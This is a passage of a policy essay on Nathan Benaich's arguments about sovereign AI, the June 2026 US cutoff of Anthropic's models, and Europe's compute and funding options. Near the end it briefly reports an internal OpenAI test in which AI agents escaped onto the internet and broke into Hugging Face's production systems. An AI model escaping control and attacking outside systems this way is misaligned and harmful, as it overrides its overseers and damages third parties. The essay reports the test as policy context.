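- "good enough" alternatives to NVIDIA's chips

The first of these is the most original. As AI moves into law and medicine, developers need lawyers and doctors as well as cheap labour to prepare data, and rich countries have plenty of these professionals. Benaich argued that these investments would support a network of local companies, tools and standards, which would do more for a country than one flagship model.

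He gave no costs or timetable, and the chips would be by far the hardest part. His own 2024 report correctly predicted that NVIDIA's challengers would fail to significantly weaken its position. The other large suppliers that CNAS names, including AMD, Intel and Cerebras, are also American, so switching to them would reduce a country's dependence on NVIDIA but not on Washington. Even with a Korean chip designer, Rebellions, in their consortium, SK Telecom and its partners used up to 1,536 NVIDIA GPUs to train A.X K1, a large Korean model, from scratch.

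His list also omits customers. The Bennett School's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) argues that British public services buy from established technology companies by default, which leaves domestic AI firms without the large early customers they need to grow. Air Street had made the same point in 2024, when it asked British ministers to be customers instead of investors, but Benaich left it out of the *Fortune* piece.

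### Whether suppliers gain most

Benaich repeated his criticism in October 2025, a month after NVIDIA named his firm as an investment partner. According to TBPN Digest's *Nathan Benaich on the State of AI* (2025), he told interviewers that sovereign AI was largely a story that benefits foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* calls NVIDIA a primary driver and beneficiary of the term. In June 2025, Huang criticised Britain for lacking its own AI infrastructure. Dale's *Sovereign AI in 2025* (2025) calls the remark "somewhat self-serving", since such infrastructure would consist largely of NVIDIA's chips.

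It is harder to say how much of the money suppliers receive. National programmes differ widely, and not all spend public money. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025*, an account of that year's State of AI Report, notes that the €109 billion France announced was entirely private investment, while Gulf states use their sovereign wealth funds. Some countries are building clusters, and others are adapting models to their own languages.

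In the 2026 edition, Benaich estimates that selected sovereign AI programmes have pledged about $138 billion for access to computing power, infrastructure and domestic development. Some programmes have begun to deliver, but others are still choosing suppliers, so the total reflects ambition more than spending.

He compares this with the more than $30 billion in sovereign AI revenue that NVIDIA reported for its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in January 2026. NVIDIA decides which sales qualify as sovereign, and part of the revenue goes to the companies that make its chips and memory.

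The pledges run over different periods and may never be spent in full, and NVIDIA's revenue may come from countries or projects outside Benaich's selection. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore doesn't show that $108 billion is left for domestic companies, and dividing them doesn't give NVIDIA's share.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts projects instead of dollars. It covers 185 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, and NVIDIA supplies 45% of those that involve infrastructure. An infrastructure project with a published budget needs only $2 million of public money to qualify and counts the same as one worth billions, so NVIDIA's share of the money could be much higher or lower than 45%. Its share of projects was 52% in May, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Powers 52% Of Sovereign AI Projects* (2026). The fall doesn't necessarily mean that governments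 are turning away from NVIDIA, because the chips used in some newer projects, such as a shared cluster at the University of Cape Town, are undisclosed.

American companies are central to these programmes. About three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, or roughly half of the total. But none of the figures shows that suppliers gain *most*. A country that buys foreign fighter jets enriches the manufacturer but may still be safer for having them. Showing that suppliers gain most would require a breakdown of who received the money and an estimate of what the buyers got for it.

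### Partial control

Benaich's commentary ends with a choice between "symbolic ownership" and strategic infrastructure, and a warning that no country can isolate itself. Few of his opponents would dispute this warning. Brookings (2026) accepts that no country can separate itself entirely from the global foundations of AI, but treats some aims of sovereign AI as valid and asks how governments can manage their dependence. CNAS takes much the same view, that countries choose which layers matter most to them and accept foreign suppliers for the rest.

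It then matters how easily someone else can take each layer away. A foreign government can stop a service that runs abroad almost at once, as Washington did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. It has much less power over chips already installed in another country. It can block new chips, spare parts or software updates, but the existing machines should keep working for some time. Downloaded weights are harder still to withdraw. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses wrong dependency* is sceptical of sovereign AI in general, but concedes that a model trained and hosted at home is not exposed to American export controls, and calls this a valuable guarantee, particularly for defence.

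By this measure, Benaich's two main examples are very different. OpenAI helps run Stargate UAE and owns the model, so the UAE would have little protection if Washington turned against it. A French ministry that ran Mistral's weights on chips it already had could keep using them after a cutoff, at least until the hardware wore out.

Partial control can also be enough for a particular purpose. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how technology companies turn political ideas of sovereignty into products such as sovereign clouds, which would support Benaich's suspicion of the label. But one of those ideas is that a state should control the flow of data across its borders, and a local data centre can help with that whatever chips it uses. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model the Swiss trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the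 adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

Apertus and the other government-backed national models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. They are useful for tasks that a modest model can handle, but would be a poor substitute for the best American systems in demanding work.

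A country may also want some AI capacity of its own to bargain with. Chatham House argues that energy may give middle powers their greatest leverage, because energy shortages could hold back even the United States by 2030. The UAE has already used its energy and money to obtain American chips, but it had to accept American conditions on who could use them. Benaich adopted a version of this argument in 2026, when he urged Europe to build enough domestic capability to withstand a cutoff and to use land with a power supply as leverage.

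## The June 2026 cutoff of Anthropic's models and whether Europe can build its own

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns that users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

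American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5, which Anthropic had built to bring Mythos's capabilities to the general public, returned later. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 customers regained access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

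Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A European customer therefore could not count on avoiding restrictions by switching to another American lab.

### Benaich's case for a European model

Air Street Press published Benaich's essay "Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty" about a week into the cutoff, before anyone knew how long it would last. He argues that hospitals, banks and defence ministries increasingly run on American AI, so a single directive from Washington can disrupt all of them at once. The June order was a mild example, because few institutions could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the four days since its release, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models.

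Benaich then argues that AI systems are starting to improve themselves. Once they do much of an economy's research and programming, he writes, a country without a frontier model "loses control of the inputs to everything else", and the leaders' advantage grows every month. He gave no evidence for this in June. In October he cited Anthropic's internal index, according to which Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still set the tasks and supervised the work, and he accepts that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement.

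Despite this, the essay sets Europe a modest goal. Benaich says Europe cannot match American spending and should seek leverage instead. A country needs a credible model "on its own soil" that is "good enough" to get it through a cutoff without disaster. The country could then negotiate for access to better models without being desperate.

These arguments don't fit together well. If a country without a frontier model loses control of its whole economy, a second-best model will not prevent that, and if the leaders' advantage keeps growing, that model will fall further behind each year. But a hospital that uses AI to sort scans only needs a model that can do that task, however far ahead the best American system is. The essay therefore makes a better case that a European model would keep services running than that it would keep Europe competitive.

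Benaich says little about how Europe would get such a model. His example of past success is the UK financial regulator's "sandbox", which from 2016 let start-ups test products on real customers under supervision. He credits it with helping London produce Revolut, Wise and Monzo. Unlike a company building such a model, they did not need thousands of GPUs before they could offer a product.

He also moves between "a country" and "Europe" without saying who should own the model, which matters a great deal for a country the size of the UK. *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026) reports on an open letter to Brussels from 59 technology founders and scientists. One of them, Piotr Sankowski, says national silos are holding Europe back. If each government took "on its own soil" literally, Europe would get more of these national models.

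### Land and power as a bargaining chip

In the October report, Benaich writes that a domestic data centre does not give a country control over the models inside it. He credits this point to his June essay, but it is much closer to his 2025 commentary. He adds that a credible alternative needs sustained spending on researchers, computing power, energy and "successive model generations". He also suggests that Europe could use data centre capacity and land with a power supply as a new source of leverage, if it can make its energy prices and planning rules competitive.

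American companies do need sites. Benaich cites Data Center Watch, which counted at least 45 US projects, worth nearly $68 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026. A European government that could quickly offer a site with power would have something valuable to sell.

It is less clear what that government could do in a dispute after the data centre had opened. The government could cut off the power, but if the site mainly served European customers, those customers would suffer first. The threat would be more serious if an American lab trained its models there, but the lab would foresee that risk and could demand legal protection or build elsewhere.

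Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, rejects the idea that Europe should offer hyperscalers energy and permitting incentives in order to secure frontier models. Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, is closer to Benaich. He wants the EU to make the United States depend on it in some areas while reducing its own dependence in others.

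The June cutoff is weak evidence for the value of any kind of leverage. Washington acted on a security concern and barred citizens of allied countries along with everyone else, with no sign that it wanted a concession from Europe. A working fallback model would have helped Europe whatever Washington's motive, while a bargaining chip would have helped only if officials had been willing to bargain.

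Air Street's latest publication on the subject, a guide called "What does European AI sovereignty require?", also emphasises continuity. Air Street Press released it on 30 November and describes it as covering "model access, control, and the ability to keep critical systems running". The guide carries the firm's name, not Benaich's.

### What changed after 2025

In his 2025 *Fortune* commentary, Benaich called owning a model "symbolic" if the chips, data pipelines and skilled labour behind it remained foreign, but a year later he wanted Europe to have its own model.

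| Subject | June 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a model | Symbolic while the layers beneath it are foreign | Necessary, though it need not be the best | Part of the domestic capability that keeps essential work running |
| Data centres | Building one at home does not make a country sovereign | Companies should hold their own computing power where it counts | A domestic site gives no control over the models inside, but may be a bargaining chip |
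| American chips | A main cause of dependence | Not discussed | Countries keep returning to NVIDIA |
| Overall aim | Strategic infrastructure, not isolation | Leverage, not parity | Continuity and leverage |

Benaich has never thought that a country should try to do everything itself, and he has consistently doubted that Europe could match the largest American companies. But in 2025 he treated the rapid ageing of models as a reason not to own one, and by 2026 he saw even a model behind the frontier as useful insurance.

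The change is reasonable, and Air Street's tests for public investment help explain it. One test concerned how likely a friendly country was to cut off access. A British or French official could have called that risk remote before June 2026, but that was much harder to argue afterwards.

The "good enough" standard mostly reconciles the two positions. A country with a modest model on chips it already owns still depends on America for its next set of chips, as Benaich argued in 2025, but it can keep running the model for some time after a cutoff. Owning the chips has practical value for that purpose, so he should have withdrawn the word "symbolic", but the June essay doesn't mention the earlier commentary.

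He also never says what "good enough" means in practice, such as a test score, a list of services or a length of time that the model must cover. Perino and Canton Ferrer (2026), two researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, offer a more practical approach in *Sovereign AI*. They propose judging sovereignty separately for each use, and mapping the alternatives along with the cost and time needed to switch to them. A tax office and a cyber defence unit could reach very different answers by that method.

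### American and European spending

In June, Benaich said American technology companies were spending an estimated $450 billion a year on AI infrastructure. In October he used $733 billion, the total capital spending that four US hyperscalers had forecast for 2026. He compared that figure with the EU's initial €1 billion contribution to its gigafactories, a planned group of very large AI data centres. The wider European plan seeks up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion from private investors.

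Benaich rightly warns that these are different measures. The American figure is one year of spending by four companies on everything they build, including sites in Europe. The €1 billion is a first public contribution to one programme and leaves out other European investment. The full €30 billion makes a fairer comparison, although Europe still has to raise much of it. At $1.15 to the euro, the four American companies would spend €30 billion in about 17 days.

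Mistral borrowed $830 million from banks for its site with 13,800 NVIDIA GPUs, according to theCUBE Research. That is about $60,000 per GPU if the loan covers the whole cost. At the same price, the first €1 billion would buy about 19,000 GPUs and the full €30 billion about 570,000. Air Street listed 550,000 as running at Colossus 2 in October, so even if all the money arrived and went to a single site, Europe would only roughly match what one American company already had in one place.

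### What Europe and South Korea can train

A country can train a large model with far fewer chips than that. SK Telecom and its partners used at most 1,536 GPUs for A.X K1, which came out of a South Korean sovereign AI effort. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* describes that effort as a push for autonomy from chips to models, with a multi-billion-dollar state budget. EUROPA, a European consortium formed to build a model, would have about four times as many chips as A.X K1 used (6,000), and Mistral's site would have nine times as many.

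Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, which has chips of a similar generation, work out to 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU. At that rate, Mistral's 13,800 GPUs would equal about 34,500 H100s, roughly twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. At 40% of peak speed, Mistral's GPUs would take about three months to perform 10^26 operations, the American reporting threshold that was slightly above the compute used to train GPT-4.

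That is enough computing power to train a useful model, but well short of the frontier. Colossus 2 has about 40 times as many GPUs, so a training run that used all of them for three months would take around ten years at Mistral's site. Air Street still listed the site as unfinished in October.

The results so far are less encouraging than the chip counts. In *EU AI*, two people who run an independent European lab argue that the United States and China have about ten competitive labs each, that Europe has one at most, and that Mistral has fallen significantly further behind over the past year. They are not neutral, because they compete with Mistral for attention and money. But CNAS also finds that government-backed models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. A few thousand GPUs are more than enough to produce a large model, as South Korea has shown, but no country has yet kept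 up with the frontier using so few.

### Whether Europe needs its own model

The cutoff ended quickly, but Benaich argued in October that it had still made the dependency "concrete", because Washington could withdraw critical technology with immediate effect. He is right that even a short cutoff proves Washington has this power. The cutoff may have been short partly because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. American customers therefore had their own reasons to want them back, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected. If AI companies learn to check users' nationality reliably, a future order could shut out only foreigners, with much less political opposition in the United States.

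Another objection, from Barczentewicz, is that many public and private tasks can use smaller systems, and that a specialised system can sometimes match or beat a general frontier model. This makes a cutoff less alarming but also makes Benaich's fallback more realistic, since a European model would not have to be very good to replace an American one in routine work.

However, most of the value may lie outside routine work. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026), the gap in economic value between frontier output and merely good output widened over the previous year. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that countries that cannot use the best systems will depend on those that can, so leaders should secure access before trying to own every model. Benaich dismisses this approach as asking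 instead of building, and mocks the G7's proposal for a "trusted partners" scheme. The events of June give him some support, since the approved organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 first were American.

#### Chinese open-weight models

The alternative that is hardest for Benaich to argue against is downloading a Chinese model. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the frontier. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports on a Mozilla study that found open models gaining ground in capability, cost and adoption. In June Benaich replied in one sentence that building on Chinese weights "trades one dependency for a thornier one", without explaining why it was thornier. A government might reasonably fear hidden flaws or that Chinese companies will stop publishing their weights. But it could keep using the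 versions it had already downloaded, which it cannot do with Fable 5.

His October report describes an internal OpenAI test in which AI agents escaped onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial AI services, the services' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained attack commands, so it turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Benaich concludes that frontier companies should make defensive tools reliably available to customers. He also wants a European model that can keep essential work going when American services are unavailable, as the Chinese model did here.

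A sensible fallback for Europe might therefore be to start with Chinese weights and have local engineers test and adapt them. An Emirati project already uses Alibaba's Qwen in this way. This approach would cost much less than training from scratch, but Europe would depend on Chinese developers for the timing and quality of each new generation.

#### Building only when needed

A cheaper goal is "AI latency", by analogy with nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly without having one. Europe would maintain the chips, power, data and engineers needed to train a model, but train one only in an emergency. Keeping the engineers' skills current would be difficult. *EU AI*, written by lab heads, describes building frontier models as a continuous practice, with know-how that begins to decay as soon as a team stops. A reserve team would therefore have to train models regularly, and Europe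 would bear much of the expense that latency was supposed to avoid. If another cutoff took effect at once, as the one in June did, Europe would also have nothing to run during the months of training.

How much this matters depends on how the market for models develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible scenarios. In one, training becomes cheap, many companies catch up and models stop being a chokepoint. In another, each generation needs more computing power, data and capital than the last, and only the largest companies can compete. Benaich's case for a European model is strongest in this second scenario, but that is also where Europe would find it hardest to build one. If training becomes cheap, Europe could build a model easily but would need it much less.

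### Who would pay for each new generation

The largest American labs have revenue to support their next models. According to Benaich, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $105 billion by late summer 2026. Mistral's $830 million loan equals about three days of that revenue.

A European fallback would struggle to cover its costs in the same way. Most customers will prefer the better American models while they are available, so the fallback will have few paying users until a cutoff. European alternatives can also cost more. eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* cites a Capgemini executive's estimate that European cloud services carry premiums of up to 40%. Private investors have shown limited interest in making up the shortfall. Shao (2026), in *Europe faces four major challenges in pursuit of AI sovereignty*, quotes Christine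 Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, as saying that European savers were financing AI but most of their money was going to the United States.

That leaves governments, which Benaich wants to be customers rather than investors, in line with Air Street's long-standing opposition to state investment in all but the youngest start-ups. Procurement could work if ministries ran some services on the European model all the time, which would give its developer a steady income and reveal faults before an emergency. But ministries would have to accept that those services would perform worse. The Oxford Internet Institute warns that buying less capable systems because they are European weakens sovereignty. It suggests contracts that guarantee continued access, or a fallback if a supplier withdraws. Such clauses would help in a commercial dispute, but an American company under a government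 order would probably have to break them.

A mid-sized country could afford the hardware for a modest fallback. If a cluster like Mistral's lasted four years, it would cost about $200 million a year before staff and electricity, and the UK has already promised up to £2 billion for public computing. Continuing to fund several generations of a model that most people don't choose to use would be much harder, and Benaich does not estimate the cost or say which budget should cover it.

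The European Commission now appears to favour industrial uses of AI over developing its own high-performance models, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*. The French and German national AI research institutes planned a smaller project, a joint centre with offices from July 2026 and operations by the end of the year, according to DW, the German broadcaster.
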